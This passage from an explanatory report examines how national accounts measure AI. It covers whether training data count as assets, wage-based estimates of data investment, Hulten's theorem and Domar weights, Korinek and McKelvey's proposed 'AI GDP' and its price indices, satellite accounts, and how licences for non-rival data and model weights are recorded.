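Those who disagreed mostly raised practical objections. Brazil's respondent wrote that training data are essential to how an AI system interprets and reasons, and that developing the data is hard to distinguish from developing the system. Romania's described the two as intertwined, because training data often feed a continuous learning process. Costa Rica's thought the answer should depend on whether a country could identify the cost. Morocco's preferred to leave the estimate to producers, since some have to buy a database they will use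 for only one application. That respondent expected a suitable questionnaire to prevent double counting.

The working group kept the exclusion in the note it endorsed. It accepted that including the data would be logical, but judged the risk of double counting too high if statisticians also recorded the datasets as assets. In the worked example, the first two treatments both give 500, so the group was choosing where to record the cost.

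The practical objections apply to both treatments. Statisticians would have had to find the cost of training data under the 2021 proposal to remove it from their estimate of data assets, and they have to find it under the endorsed rule to remove it from their estimate of AI software. They could avoid this only by not treating data as an asset. Romania's respondent also worried that once surveys covered software and AI separately, firms might misunderstand the categories and report the same spending under both.

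### Data that a firm cannot reuse

The task team gives two reasons for keeping datasets out of the value of AI systems. People who use the accounts want to see how much an economy invests in data. A dataset recorded as a separate asset can also contribute to other products, and the task team thinks this has probably happened already. If a lab trains ten models on the dataset valued at 100, the official rule records the 100 once, so statisticians don't have to divide it among the models.

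Both reasons are weak when a dataset can serve only one model. The United Nations draft therefore makes an exception that lets statisticians include data in an AI program's cost if a firm assembles the data solely as a step in making that program and cannot reuse them. A plausible case would be a set of expert answers that a lab's contract requires it to delete after training. Statisticians would then record no separate value for the dataset and value the model at 500 instead of 400, so total investment would still be 500.

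How often the exception for single-use data applies is unknown. A firm can copy and store data at little cost, so when it cannot reuse data, the reason is usually a contract, a law or the data's loss of relevance. The exception requires that the firm *cannot* reuse the data, not merely that it does not expect to. The task team calls for more research into how much AI comes from existing data and how much from data assembled for a single system. It asks countries to check whether their current estimates of R&D and AI software already include single-use data, so that they do not count the same spending again under data.

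The working group acknowledges that AI systems firms make for themselves are still valued differently from those they sell. If a lab trains a model for its own use, its accounts show a model worth 400 and a dataset worth 100. If it sells the model outright, the price has to recover the cost of the data too, so the buyer records an asset worth at least 500. In the statistics for AI software, a purchased model would thus be worth at least a quarter more than an identical one its owner built.

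If the seller keeps the dataset after the sale, the two assets together are worth 600, although the seller spent only 500. GDP counts the 100 twice by design, as it does the cost of any machine, and depreciation takes the extra 100 out of NDP as the dataset loses value. The same happens on a smaller scale when the lab keeps the model. The task team notes that the cost of using a data asset should be included in the cost of what a firm makes with it. If the dataset loses 20 of its value during the year of training, the model's full cost would be 420. The official rule thus excludes the dataset's original cost of 100 from the model's value but includes a yearly charge for using the dataset.

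### Estimating investment in data

Statistical offices cannot look up what firms spend on making data, because international accounting standards do not yet treat these costs as an asset. The task team's default method therefore estimates the spending from wages. Statisticians choose occupations whose work helps produce data, and for each one they multiply the number of employees by the average wage and by an involvement rate, the share of working time spent producing data. They then multiply the result by the ratio of output to labour costs in computer programming and information services, to cover purchased inputs, depreciation and a return on capital.

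For an occupation with 1,000 employees, an average wage of $60,000 and an involvement rate of 25 percent, the labour cost is $15 million. A mark-up of 2 would bring the estimate to $30 million, all of which counts as investment by default. In principle, statisticians should treat data that a firm uses up within a year as an input, but few countries can measure that portion, and the task team recommends adjusting for it only where there is proper evidence.

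The fullest national estimate so far is the 2026 BEA study. Santiago Calderón used a government database of occupations to select those likely to produce data assets. He then used a large sample of online job advertisements to calculate, for each occupation, the share that asked for skills such as digitisation or database management. He rounded these shares to the nearest 5 percent to get the involvement rates, setting rates below 10 percent to zero and capping the rest at 90 percent.

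On this method, American investment in own-account data and databases rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024. Counting it raises measured GDP growth between 2002 and 2024 from 2.14 to 2.21 percent a year, which adds up to about 1.5 percent over the 22 years. Adding a new asset raises the growth rate only if investment in it grows faster than the rest of the economy. Data investment did, growing 4.5 percent a year after inflation, but it is a small part of GDP. The figures also include government, whose data investment affects GDP only through depreciation, because statisticians already value public services at cost.

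Counting data as an asset has a larger effect on explanations of growth. According to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, a summary of this study and a companion paper, the change raises the contribution of information technology capital to GDP growth by about a third. Productivity growth for the economy as a whole is slightly lower, because some of the growth previously attributed to greater efficiency came from data that the accounts had not counted as capital.

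The $875 billion estimate covers far more than training data. Business and finance, computing and mathematics, and office administration occupations contribute most to it. The involvement rate is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for construction inspectors, 40 percent for data scientists, 30 percent for accountants and 10 percent for software developers. The estimate therefore mainly measures organised record-keeping across the economy, and AI labs' spending on datasets cannot be derived from it.

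The estimates are also still changing as methods develop. Statistics Canada began working on the value of data as an asset in 2019. *Recording estimates of data assets at Statistics Canada* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that the agency has since changed its original method and made the parameters and assumptions more precise. Santiago Calderón presents the American figures as experimental and lists the asset's boundary, the involvement rates, the price index and the depreciation rate as open questions.

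### Separating data work from software and research

How well wage-based estimates prevent double counting depends on how accurately they divide people's working time. The job advertisements measure how many posts call for a data skill, not how much of the week workers spend using it. If 40 percent of advertisements for an occupation mention such a skill, the method assigns 40 percent of the occupation's pay to data, even if those workers use the skill for only one afternoon a week. The method could also underestimate data work, because employers may not list routine tasks.

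BEA then adjusts the rates for overlap with R&D and software. In Santiago Calderón's example, an occupation has a 40 percent involvement rate for data, and 20 percent of its members work mainly in R&D. He reduces the rate by a fifth, to 32 percent, which assumes that researchers do as much data work as their colleagues. The right figure would be 20 percent if all the researchers were also data producers and 40 percent if none were. In an AI lab, where research staff may well build the datasets, 32 percent would probably be too high.

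The overlap with software matters less for the total. FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), a series from the US national accounts, puts the software that private firms wrote for their own use at $97.4 billion in 2024. Even if the data estimate mistakenly included all of it, the overcount would be about 11 percent of the $875 billion. The overlap with R&D could be larger, because private investment in R&D is of the same order of magnitude as investment in data.

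This investment is also hard to separate from R&D in principle. The task team excludes routine data collection from R&D unless a firm gathers the data solely or primarily for research, and it expects little data to meet that condition. AI labs may be an exception, because they collect much of their data to develop new models. The cost of one training dataset could then count as R&D, as AI software under the single-use exception, or as data. In the 2022 consultation, Canada's respondent said that dividing in-house investment between R&D, software and AI would be impossible, and Germany's said that any attempt to use existing sources to separate software from databases would be arbitrary.

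Dividing an engineer's time arbitrarily among assets does not necessarily make GDP wrong. If statisticians assign 50 percent of the time to software, 30 to research and 20 to data when the true shares are 30, 30 and 40, the software and data estimates are wrong but the total is right. GDP is overstated only when the shares add up to more than the time the engineer spent making assets. Using a single set of shares for each occupation, capped at 100 percent in total, would rule out the worst errors even where nobody knows the correct split. If each asset is estimated separately from its own sources, the shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

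For trained models, the mark-up may cause a larger error than the overlap. In the earlier example, the lab paid 100 in wages and 300 for compute. A mark-up of 2 on wages, typical of a business where labor is half of the cost, would value the model at 200. Statisticians would still subtract the full 300 of compute from the lab's output, so its value added would be −100 and GDP would be 200 instead of 400. That error of 200 is larger than the error of 100 from counting the dataset twice.

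The remedy is to ask the labs what they spend. The task team encourages countries to replace the single mark-up with specific figures for purchased inputs, depreciation and profit, and suggests surveys as one source. BEA already bases its R&D estimates mainly on surveys of actual spending, and Highfill and colleagues note that these surveys have identified AI-related R&D separately since 2019. Survey data could capture spending on computing that a mark-up on wages would miss. Statisticians would then have to remove the surveyed labs' staff from the wage-based estimates to avoid counting their work twice.

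## The case for measuring AI output without netting it out

Counting trained models as investment brings some AI production into GDP, but statisticians still subtract the tokens that a law firm buys to answer a client's question. Forecasters need to measure such sales because how much GDP rises when AI firms become more efficient depends on those firms' total sales, which can be several times their value added. Other economists want to know how large the AI economy is and how fast it is growing, and headline GDP shows little of this when businesses buy most of the output.

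### Hulten's theorem

Suppose the AI lab in the five-firm example becomes 1 percent more productive, so that it makes 1 percent more model access from the same compute, data and staff. GDP, which is 100, rises by 0.6 percent, because the improvement applies to the lab's whole output of 60. Weighting the improvement by the lab's value added of 20 would give only 0.2 percent, because it would leave out the gain from using the 40 of purchased compute and data more productively.

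Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved the general rule. For small changes,

growth in the economy's productivity = the sum, over all producers, of (sales ÷ GDP) × the producer's productivity growth.

The ratio of a producer's sales to GDP is its Domar weight, named after Evsey Domar, who in 1961 proposed using these weights to add up productivity growth across producers. Productivity here means output per unit of all inputs combined. For the whole economy, the only inputs are labour and capital, so if their quantities stay the same, GDP grows at the same rate as productivity.

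The improvement lets the lab make the same 60 of model access with 1 percent fewer inputs, which frees inputs worth 0.6. If prices reflect costs throughout the economy, those inputs produce about 0.6 of something else, and for a small change it hardly matters what they produce.

The five firms' weights are 0.05 for the utility, 0.30 for the cloud firm, 0.10 for the data firm, 0.60 for the lab and 1.00 for the app maker. They sum to 2.05, so if every firm becomes 1 percent more productive, GDP rises by 2.05 percent, because the gains accumulate along the chain. The utility and the data firm each produce 1 percent more. Power accounts for a sixth of the value of compute, so the cloud firm's output grows by 1.17 percent, of which 1 point is its own improvement. Compute is half the value of model access and data a sixth, so the lab's output grows by 1.75 percent. The app maker gets 60 percent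 of its value from the lab, so its output grows by 0.6 × 1.75 + 1, or 2.05 percent.

A forecaster therefore needs the same repeated counting that makes total sales of 205 a poor measure of production. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) describes the sum of the Domar weights as the average output multiplier of an economy's final products, meaning the total sales along the chain behind each dollar of final spending. In this example, each dollar that households spend on the app corresponds to $2.05 of total sales.

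### The same answer from value added

Forecasters can reach the same result without using gross sales if they measure productivity on value added. The lab's 1 percent improvement raises its output from 60 to 60.6 while its purchases stay at 40, so its value added rises from 20 to 20.6, or 3 percent. According to the OECD's productivity manual, the gain measured on value added equals the gain measured on gross output divided by the share of value added in output, which is a third for the lab.

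| Firm | Domar weight | Value added as share of sales | 1% gain, restated on value added | Share of GDP | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.05 | 100% | 1.0% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Cloud firm | 0.30 | 83% | 1.2% | 25% | 0.30% |
| Data firm | 0.10 | 100% | 1.0% | 10% | 0.10% |
| AI lab | 0.60 | 33% | 3.0% | 20% | 0.60% |
| App maker | 1.00 | 40% | 2.5% | 40% | 1.00% |
| Total | 2.05 | | | 100% | 2.05% |

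An analyst who multiplies one kind of gain by the other kind of weight gets the wrong effect. Multiplying the lab's 1 percent gain by its 20 percent share of GDP gives 0.2 percent, a third of the true effect. Multiplying the restated 3 percent gain by the Domar weight gives 1.8 percent, three times the true effect. The two kinds of gain can differ widely in real data. Schreyer (2001), in an article introducing *The OECD Productivity Manual*, reports that productivity in Finland's machinery industry grew by 2.7 percent a year between 1990 and 1998 on gross output and by 7.8 percent on value added.

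Some economists have taken the large sum of the weights as evidence that trade between industries magnifies technical progress. Syrquin (1987), in *Growth accounting with intermediate inputs and the transmission of technical change*, called this effect "more illusory than real", because the same total can be calculated as a weighted average of one set of industry rates or a weighted sum of another. The table supports this. The 2.05 percent is real, but it can appear as small gains that the chain amplifies or larger gains that it averages, depending on how the analyst measures each firm.

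Company boundaries also affect the weights but not the forecast. If the lab takes over the cloud firm, the merged company still sells model access for 60, and the weights sum to only 1.75. But when both halves of the merged company improve by 1 percent, its productivity rises by 1.5 percent. Its effect is therefore 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 percent, which equals the sum of the two firms' earlier effects, 0.3 and 0.6.

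Imports change the result. Schreyer notes that the two productivity measures are equal for a whole economy only if it is closed. If the cloud firm and its utility were abroad, GDP in the example would be 70, because the lab would import its compute for 30. A 1 percent gain at the lab would still add 0.6, or 0.86 percent of GDP.

Hulten's theorem therefore supports publishing gross sales alongside GDP, as the supply and use tables already do for broad product groups, but not including them in GDP. A forecaster who knows only the lab's value added of 20 cannot tell how much a cheaper way of running models would be worth.

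### Large improvements

The theorem is exact only for tiny changes, and improvements in AI are not tiny. If the lab's productivity doubles or halves, the effect on GDP depends on how easily the app maker can vary its mix of inputs and on whether workers and equipment can move between firms.

| How the economy adjusts | Lab's productivity doubles | Lab's productivity halves |
|---|---|---|
| The app maker always spends 60 percent of its revenue on model access | +52% | −34% |
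| The app maker needs its inputs in fixed proportions; workers and equipment can change firms | +43% | −38% |
| The app maker needs its inputs in fixed proportions; nobody can move | 0% | −50% |

In the last row, the app maker has no staff to use twice as much model access, so the extra is worthless, while a shortage stops half its production. In the middle row, model access becomes so cheap that its Domar weight falls from 0.60 to 0.43, and a second doubling would raise GDP by only 27 percent.

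Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, worked out the general correction, which depends on how the Domar weights change. When industries need each other's products and cannot easily replace them, productivity gains raise output less than the weights imply, and losses lower it more. Walmart and American electricity producers each had sales of about 4 percent of GDP, yet a large cut in electricity would do far more damage than a similar cut at Walmart. Allowing for the change in oil's weight during the 1970s nearly triples the estimated effect of the oil shocks on world output, from 0.23 to 0.61 percent. Over the long run, spending shifts toward industries that improve slowly, and Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this took 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

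If AI keeps improving while the work around it does not, the same shift would shrink AI's weight. AI's weight grows where AI can replace other inputs, because buyers then spend more on it as it gets cheaper. The theorem also assumes competitive prices and constant returns to scale, and both assumptions are doubtful here. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the main segments of the AI hardware industry as oligopolies with high profit margins. Constant returns are doubtful because a lab's training costs do not grow with the number of its customers.

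Published forecasts of AI's effect on growth depend heavily on their inputs. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of Hulten's theorem that multiplies the share of tasks AI affects by the average cost saving on each. Its working-paper version put the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported roughly 0.55 percent in June 2026. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) used the same kind of formula and arrived at about 20 percent, assuming that AI can take on 19.9 percent of tasks, that it raises productivity on them by 175.1 percent, and that labour accounts for 57 percent of costs.

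A productivity gain of 175 percent is too large for the simple multiplication to be reliable. The affected tasks have a weight of 0.199 × 0.57, or about 0.11. If workers can move freely between tasks and the economy shifts strongly toward the cheaper ones, the total gain is the full 20 percent. It is 12 percent if spending shares stay constant, and 8 percent if production needs all tasks in fixed proportions.

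None of these forecasts uses the sales of AI companies. When AI speeds up a task, the weight is what producers spend on that task, which is mostly wages. The lab's weight of 0.60 applies to improvements in how it produces model access, such as a cheaper way to answer the same question. For a law firm whose lawyers handle twice as many cases with a research tool, the weight comes from the lawyers' pay rather than the tool's sales.

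AI companies' sales become more informative when AI helps to make AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an AI sector that gradually replaces its own workers with its own output. Once AI does all the work it can do for the makers of final goods, the sector's Domar weight is

a ÷ (1 − e × b),

where a is the share of final producers' costs that goes to such work, b is the equivalent share in the AI sector, and e is how much of that work in the AI sector AI already does. With a at 0.4 and b at 0.5, the weight doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 as e goes from zero to one. Final producers spend no larger share of their revenue on AI, but each improvement in AI now also makes the next unit of AI cheaper to produce. Ordinary value added leaves out the AI that the sector uses up itself, so the growing weight would not appear there.

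### A separate GDP for AI

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, want to see the AI sector as a whole. Its activity is scattered across cloud computing, software, professional services and other industries. The two economists propose an "AI GDP", which covers the economic value associated with computation by AI rather than with human work. (Korinek also works for Anthropic, but did this research in his academic posts.)

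They ask the reader to imagine that all data centres and AI research labs are on an island with its own national accounts, while people and power stations are elsewhere. The island exports AI services to the human economy and imports electricity and labour. Training a model is investment because it adds to the island's stock of model capital. AI that the labs use in their own research never leaves the island, so it is not an export. Chips and data centres are also investment, but the island imports them, so the two entries cancel. The island's GDP is its exports plus investment minus imports.

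In the five-firm example, the cloud firm and the lab would be on the island. They export model access for 60 and import power for 5, the data service for 10, and labour for 23 (8 for the cloud firm and 15 for the lab). AI GDP is 60 − 38 = 22, which equals the two firms' combined profit before depreciation (17 and 5) because the measure subtracts wages as well as purchases. Ordinary value added for the two firms is 45. The measure therefore subtracts more inputs than GDP does, but it does not net out the island's sales to other businesses, which count in full as exports whether a household or an app maker buys them.

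### How the estimate works

Company accounts don't separate AI from other business, so Korinek and McKelvey estimate output from the electricity that American AI data centres use. They convert projected power use into hours of use for each type of chip, based on the chips' power ratings and each type's share of the total stock. They then multiply those hours by the lowest contract rental rate they found for each chip, held constant over time. The resulting estimates of spending on compute are $36.9 billion in 2023, $90.5 billion in 2024 and $219.2 billion in 2025. A separate estimate from worldwide chip sales shows faster growth, 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025.

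Almost no data exist on how firms divide compute between training and inference, so the estimate assumes an even split. Half of the 2025 total, $109.58 billion, is the value of training. The other half is multiplied by 1.5 to get the revenue from AI services, with the extra 50 percent standing for the return on the models and for the software around them. Imports are then subtracted. Power costs are based on industrial electricity prices, and data centre wages are based on an assumed number of staff per unit of floor space. The labour needed to build and run AI services is set at 10 percent of inference compute.

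| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | How the authors get it | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Half of compute spending | 109.58 |
| Sales of AI services | The other half × 1.5 | 164.38 |
| Wages in data centres | Assumed staffing | −0.38 |
| Electricity | Estimated use × industrial price | −11.90 |
| Labour behind AI services | 10% of inference compute | −10.96 |
| Total | | 250.72 |

The 2025 total of about $251 billion is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It is a gross figure, so it does not subtract the depreciation of chips and models. The same method gives $41.9 billion for 2023 and $102.5 billion for 2024, so nominal AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

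Real growth, which removes price changes, was 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025. Almost all of the gap comes from the price indices. The index for inference tracks the price of the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Those prices fell by about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to benchmark questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the index reduces the gain to 16 times, a price fall of 94 percent. Spending on inference grew 2.4-fold in 2025, which multiplied by 16 gives real growth of about 39-fold. The index for training uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year.

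With these indices combined, real AI GDP rose 27-fold in 2025 while its dollar value rose 2.4-fold, which implies that the price of AI output fell by 91 percent. In 2023 dollars, AI GDP went from $42 billion to $31 trillion in two years, more than the American economy produces. The $31 trillion is what the AI of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. People bought far less AI at those prices, and no buyer would have paid that much for the AI of 2025.

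### Can AI GDP be added to ordinary GDP?

Adding AI GDP to the GDP of the whole economy would count the same production twice. In the five-firm example, the app's price of 100 already includes the 22 of AI GDP. The human economy produces the app for 100, exports 38 to the island and imports 60 from it, so its own GDP is 78, and adding the island's 22 gives 100. Korinek and McKelvey say that AI GDP corresponds conceptually to AI's contribution to the GDP of the whole economy.

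Official GDP may nevertheless omit parts of their estimate. If statisticians miss some of the cost of training when they value models that firms build for themselves, the $109.58 billion includes investment missing from the accounts. The estimate also values AI services that users get free, because it starts from the compute firms use, not what customers pay. This helps explain why its $164 billion of services revenue, an estimate of what the services would sell for, is far above the sales that the leading labs report. The figure also includes inference that companies such as Google and Meta run inside their own products.

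A reader of Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, objected in a comment that GDP is consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, and asked what AI adds that none of these includes. The objection is sound for dollars that people actually spend, and the paper largely accepts that existing accounts handle AI adequately while it is a small input. But the GDP formula does not determine how much AI a dollar buys, and most of the growth in the paper's estimates comes from increases in that amount.

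### What the assumptions do to the total

The even split and the markup of 1.5 are both rough. The 2025 figure changes as follows when they vary and total compute spending, power costs and the 10 percent for services labour stay the same.

| Inference share of compute | Markup of 1.2 | Markup of 1.5 | Markup of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $213 billion | $233 billion | $266 billion |
| 50% | $218 billion | $251 billion | $306 billion |
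| 70% | $222 billion | $268 billion | $345 billion |

The markup matters more than the split. Even a large error in either leaves the total within about 40 percent of the published figure, whereas an error in estimated compute spending passes through to the total almost one for one. Because the paper uses the same split and markup every year, these assumptions cannot affect nominal growth much. If AI companies' margins were shrinking, true growth would be lower, and the paper cannot rule this out. The split does affect real growth, because the price index for inference falls much faster than the one for training.

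The method also values AI by what it costs to produce plus an assumed margin. A data centre that spends a billion dollars on computing for failed training runs therefore adds a billion dollars to AI GDP. Statisticians value research and in-house software in much the same way, but the weakness is more serious when the whole estimate depends on valuing output by cost.

### Whether benchmark gains are output

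Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) compares two price indexes built from 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. A matched-model index follows the price of each model from month to month. It misses most improvements, because better models usually arrive as new products at similar prices. A hedonic index estimates the price of a given level of quality across all models on sale, here using a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7 percent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 percent. Other reasonable treatments of error in the capability scale gave falls of 29 to 59 percent.

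Zhu also cites an OECD index that fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58 percent a year, and an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing a task at a fixed standard has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. The next table applies each rate to the 2.4-fold growth in spending on inference in 2025. The estimates cover different periods and products, so the comparison is only illustrative.

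| Source of the price index | Price fall per year | Implied growth of real inference output in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |
| Emberson and Roodman | 92% | 31-fold |
| OECD | 58% | 5.8-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | 40% | 4.0-fold |
| Zhu, matched-model | 7% | 2.6-fold |

Much of the difference comes from which customers' prices an index tracks. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model in each tier, which suits a customer who switches whenever a cheaper model reaches the same score. Many customers don't do this, and Korinek and McKelvey say that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. An index of every model for sale gives more weight to the prices such customers face, though posted prices still leave out discounts.

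Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the improvement. Zhu could test nine benchmarks in the core of the capability scale, and six showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions in training. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the estimated price fall, in one treatment by more than half. A benchmark can thus rank models correctly but poorly measure how much better one is than another, and a price index depends on the size of that difference. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, although the data cover few models and rely on token counts from a single date.

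Even a perfect capability score would not show how much the capability is worth. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and much less so beyond it, so a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted output does not mean a twentyfold rise in value to users. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain, but add that the estimates could also understate value, since users often get more from digital services than they pay for. They think growth would remain extraordinary even if the quality adjustment were somewhat too generous. The price estimates in the table are consistent with this, since all of them imply growth of at least 160 percent, but most are far below 2,600 percent.

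The island analogy itself supports a lower measure of growth, based on what the AI island could buy from the human economy. By that measure, the island grew at about the nominal rate of 145 percent a year, less ordinary inflation. A country whose exports become 94 percent cheaper every year cannot buy 27 times as many imports. The paper compares this to "immiserizing growth", the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's term for an expansion that falling export prices offset.

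### What the authors claim for the measure

Korinek and McKelvey present AI GDP as a complement to ordinary GDP, which they expect to keep serving its main purpose of tracking human economic welfare. They don't claim that current errors in measuring AI are large enough to change the headline figures materially. As an upper bound, they calculate that if every quality gain in AI had passed directly into final products, the gains would have added 2 percentage points to American real GDP in 2024 and 4 in 2025.

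Hulten's theorem helps show how loose this bound is. AI services revenue of $68 billion in 2024 was about 0.23 percent of American GDP. Multiplying that share by the 1,500 percent gain from a sixteenfold improvement gives about 3.5 percent, close to the bound for 2025. If buyers instead spent a constant share of their budgets on AI, the same improvement would raise GDP by only about 0.6 percent. If they needed AI in fixed proportion to everything else, the gain could not exceed the 0.23 percent of GDP they spent on it.

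The paper's main argument is about the future. Better chips and free online services made workers more productive, but the number of workers and the hours in their day limited how much these technologies could add. AI may become a substitute for labour, which would weaken that limit. The price of AI services might then fall more slowly, because the alternative to buying them would be paying a person rather than using last year's model. Growth in AI capacity that hardly shows in GDP today would begin to show, perhaps suddenly. The paper warns that finance ministries might not foresee a fall in revenue from taxes on wages, and that central banks might misjudge how much the economy can produce.

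This is a good reason to track compute and AI prices now, since statistical offices take years to build new series. It is a weaker reason to combine them into one growth rate. Using a different price index cuts that rate from 39-fold to fourfold, so it would be of little use to a ministry that wants to know how quickly AI could replace paid work.

### Satellite accounts

A satellite account is a set of statistics that rearranges and extends the national accounts for one subject without changing GDP. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) explains that national accountants develop these accounts for parts of the economy that span several industries or are hard to identify in the standard classifications. BEA has produced one for the digital economy, which it last updated in December 2023. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek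 and McKelvey, 2026) calls on statistical agencies to start developing AI satellite accounts now.

For the five firms, a satellite account could list compute sales of 30 and model sales of 60, along with the 45 of value added in the cloud firm and the lab and their wage bill of 23. It could also give forecasters the lab's Domar weight, and include the AI GDP of 22 for readers who find the island measure useful. GDP would still be 100, so the account would meet both reasons for keeping AI's sales visible without double counting. Statisticians could also publish several price indices side by side while they work out which is best.

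Getting the data is the harder problem because, as Carpinelli and colleagues note, the largest cloud companies do not separate AI from conventional computing in their accounts. A satellite account based on estimated power use, a guessed split between uses and an assumed markup would be uncertain because those inputs are. Surveys asking firms how they divide compute between training and inference, and what they charge for each, would improve the account more than any refinement of the method.

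Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, look beyond the AI sector to the firms that use its products. They expect existing statistics to be poor at capturing changes in the quality of services and the organisation of work, and inputs that cross borders. They recommend more detailed statistics about tasks and outcomes. For the law firm with the research tool, that could mean recording its lawyers' research hours, the number of cases they complete and the results. A satellite account would list the firm's payment of 5 for the tool, while these records would help show whether the tool had saved its lawyers any time.

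## Whether an input that can be copied without limit can be double counted

All three positions on measuring AI depend on knowing when statisticians have counted an input twice. This is easy to tell with flour, because a bakery can use each kilo only once. But a dataset or a set of weights can go into a thousand products at the same time, so "double counting" can mean either recording the same payment or cost twice, which is an error, or letting one asset contribute to many products, which is normal for any asset.

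*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) reports that HarperCollins licenses titles for AI training at $5,000 each and splits the fee equally with the author. An analyst who adds the publisher's $5,000 to the author's $2,500 gets $7,500 from a payment of $5,000. Statisticians avoid this by subtracting the author's share from the publisher's output. If the publisher also licenses the same title to a second lab for $5,000, the correct total is $10,000, because two labs have each paid for the text.

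GDP adds up payments, not uses. An oven helps make thousands of loaves, and the price of each loaf covers a small part of the oven's cost. A dataset has no capacity limit, so its users may together pay many times what it cost to make, or nothing at all. Its cost is then a poor guide to its value, but GDP still counts no payment twice. It would be an error to charge the dataset's full cost to every product. If it cost 100 and a thousand products depend on it, 100 of spending would be counted as 100,000.

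### The theory of non-rival inputs

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) shows why the value of a non-rival input cannot be worked out like that of labour or machines. Suppose a firm with 100 workers and a dataset produces 100 units of output, and would produce 200 with 100 more workers using the same dataset. Suppose also that 1 percent more data would raise output by 0.5 percent. In a perfectly competitive market, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The workers would earn 100, which is all of the output, and the owner of the data would be due another 50.

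The firm cannot pay out 150 when it has produced only 100. Romer concluded that the owner of a non-rival input must be able to charge more than the cost of an extra copy, or somebody must pay for the work in another way. An analyst who estimated data's contribution by this method and added it to everyone else's income would overstate output by half. Statisticians avoid the problem by recording what the owner actually receives.

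Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020). Sharing data takes nothing away from the original user, so output is higher when more firms use the same data. But firms may hoard data because they fear that competitors will use it to displace them. Jones and Tonetti find that giving consumers ownership of their data can bring the economy close to the best outcome, because consumers weigh their privacy against the gain from selling to many firms. If a firm licenses a previously hoarded dataset to four others, and they use it to make more or better products, the resulting rise in GDP is real growth.

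Non-rivalry has limits in practice. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data can lose their usefulness through contamination. For example, a set of test questions no longer measures a model's ability once the questions have leaked into its training data. Statisticians would treat that as a loss in the asset's value, because the questions still exist.

Economists who treat knowledge as capital often divide the economy into an upstream sector, which produces knowledge, and a downstream sector, which pays to use it. Romer's model has a similar structure, with a research sector that sells designs to manufacturers of machines, who supply the producers of final goods. Suppose that the downstream sector sells households products worth 1,000, after paying 850 for labour and ordinary capital and 150 for the use of existing knowledge. The upstream sector spends 120 on developing new knowledge.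 Then

GDP = household products + new knowledge = 1,000 + 120 = 1,120.

The payment of 150 is already in the price of the products, so adding it would be double counting in the strict sense. The 120 has to be added, because this year's products do not use the new knowledge. The answer is the same whether one firm pays the whole 150 or thirty firms pay 5 each.

### Originals, copies and licences

A model's owner can sell the weights outright, allow others to distribute them, or license copies. A draft United Nations chapter on investment, written for the 2025 SNA, gives the rules for such transactions in software and other intellectual property. The table also includes rules from earlier papers for exclusive sales and short reproduction licences.

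| What the buyer gets | How statisticians record the payment | Effect on total investment |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with exclusive rights | Sale of an existing asset: the buyer's investment rises and the seller's falls | None |
| A right to reproduce, with responsibility for distribution, support and maintenance | Sale of all or part of the original | None |
| A right to reproduce on terms like those of ordinary rental | Purchase of a service | None |
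| A copy to use for more than a year, with the risks and rewards of ownership | Purchase of a new asset | Rises by the price |
| Use in return for regular payments, without a long-term contract | Purchase of a service | None |
| Use in return for a large first payment and smaller later ones | The first payment buys an asset and the later ones buy services | Rises by the first payment |

An exclusive sale leaves total investment unchanged because the original already counted as investment when the seller made it. If the seller made the original to sell it, only the buyer's purchase counts as investment. The Eurostat-IMF task team applies the same principles to data. When a firm buys a dataset with exclusive rights, its investment and the seller's disposal cancel out if both are in the same country. A dataset bought without exclusive rights is treated as a copy, and the purchase can add to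 investment.

Real contracts can be hard to place in the table. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list an agreement between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp worth more than $250 million over five years. The five-year term suggests that OpenAI has bought an asset. But to count as the owner of its copy, OpenAI must also bear the risks and take the rewards of using it. If statisticians judge that OpenAI does not meet this test, the payments are intermediate consumption, and GDP over the five years is lower by the whole amount than if they were investment. News Corp takes part of its fee as credits for OpenAI's services, which are payment in kind, so leaving them out would understate the output of both companies.

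Cloud companies that resell a lab's model raise a similar question. If a cloud company's licence lets it rent out software by use, the copy is its own fixed asset. If the company only collects fees and passes on a share, the draft suggests that statisticians treat it as buying a service from the publisher and selling one to the user, because this may be more practical than separating out the company's margin. GDP is the same either way, as with gross and net revenue.

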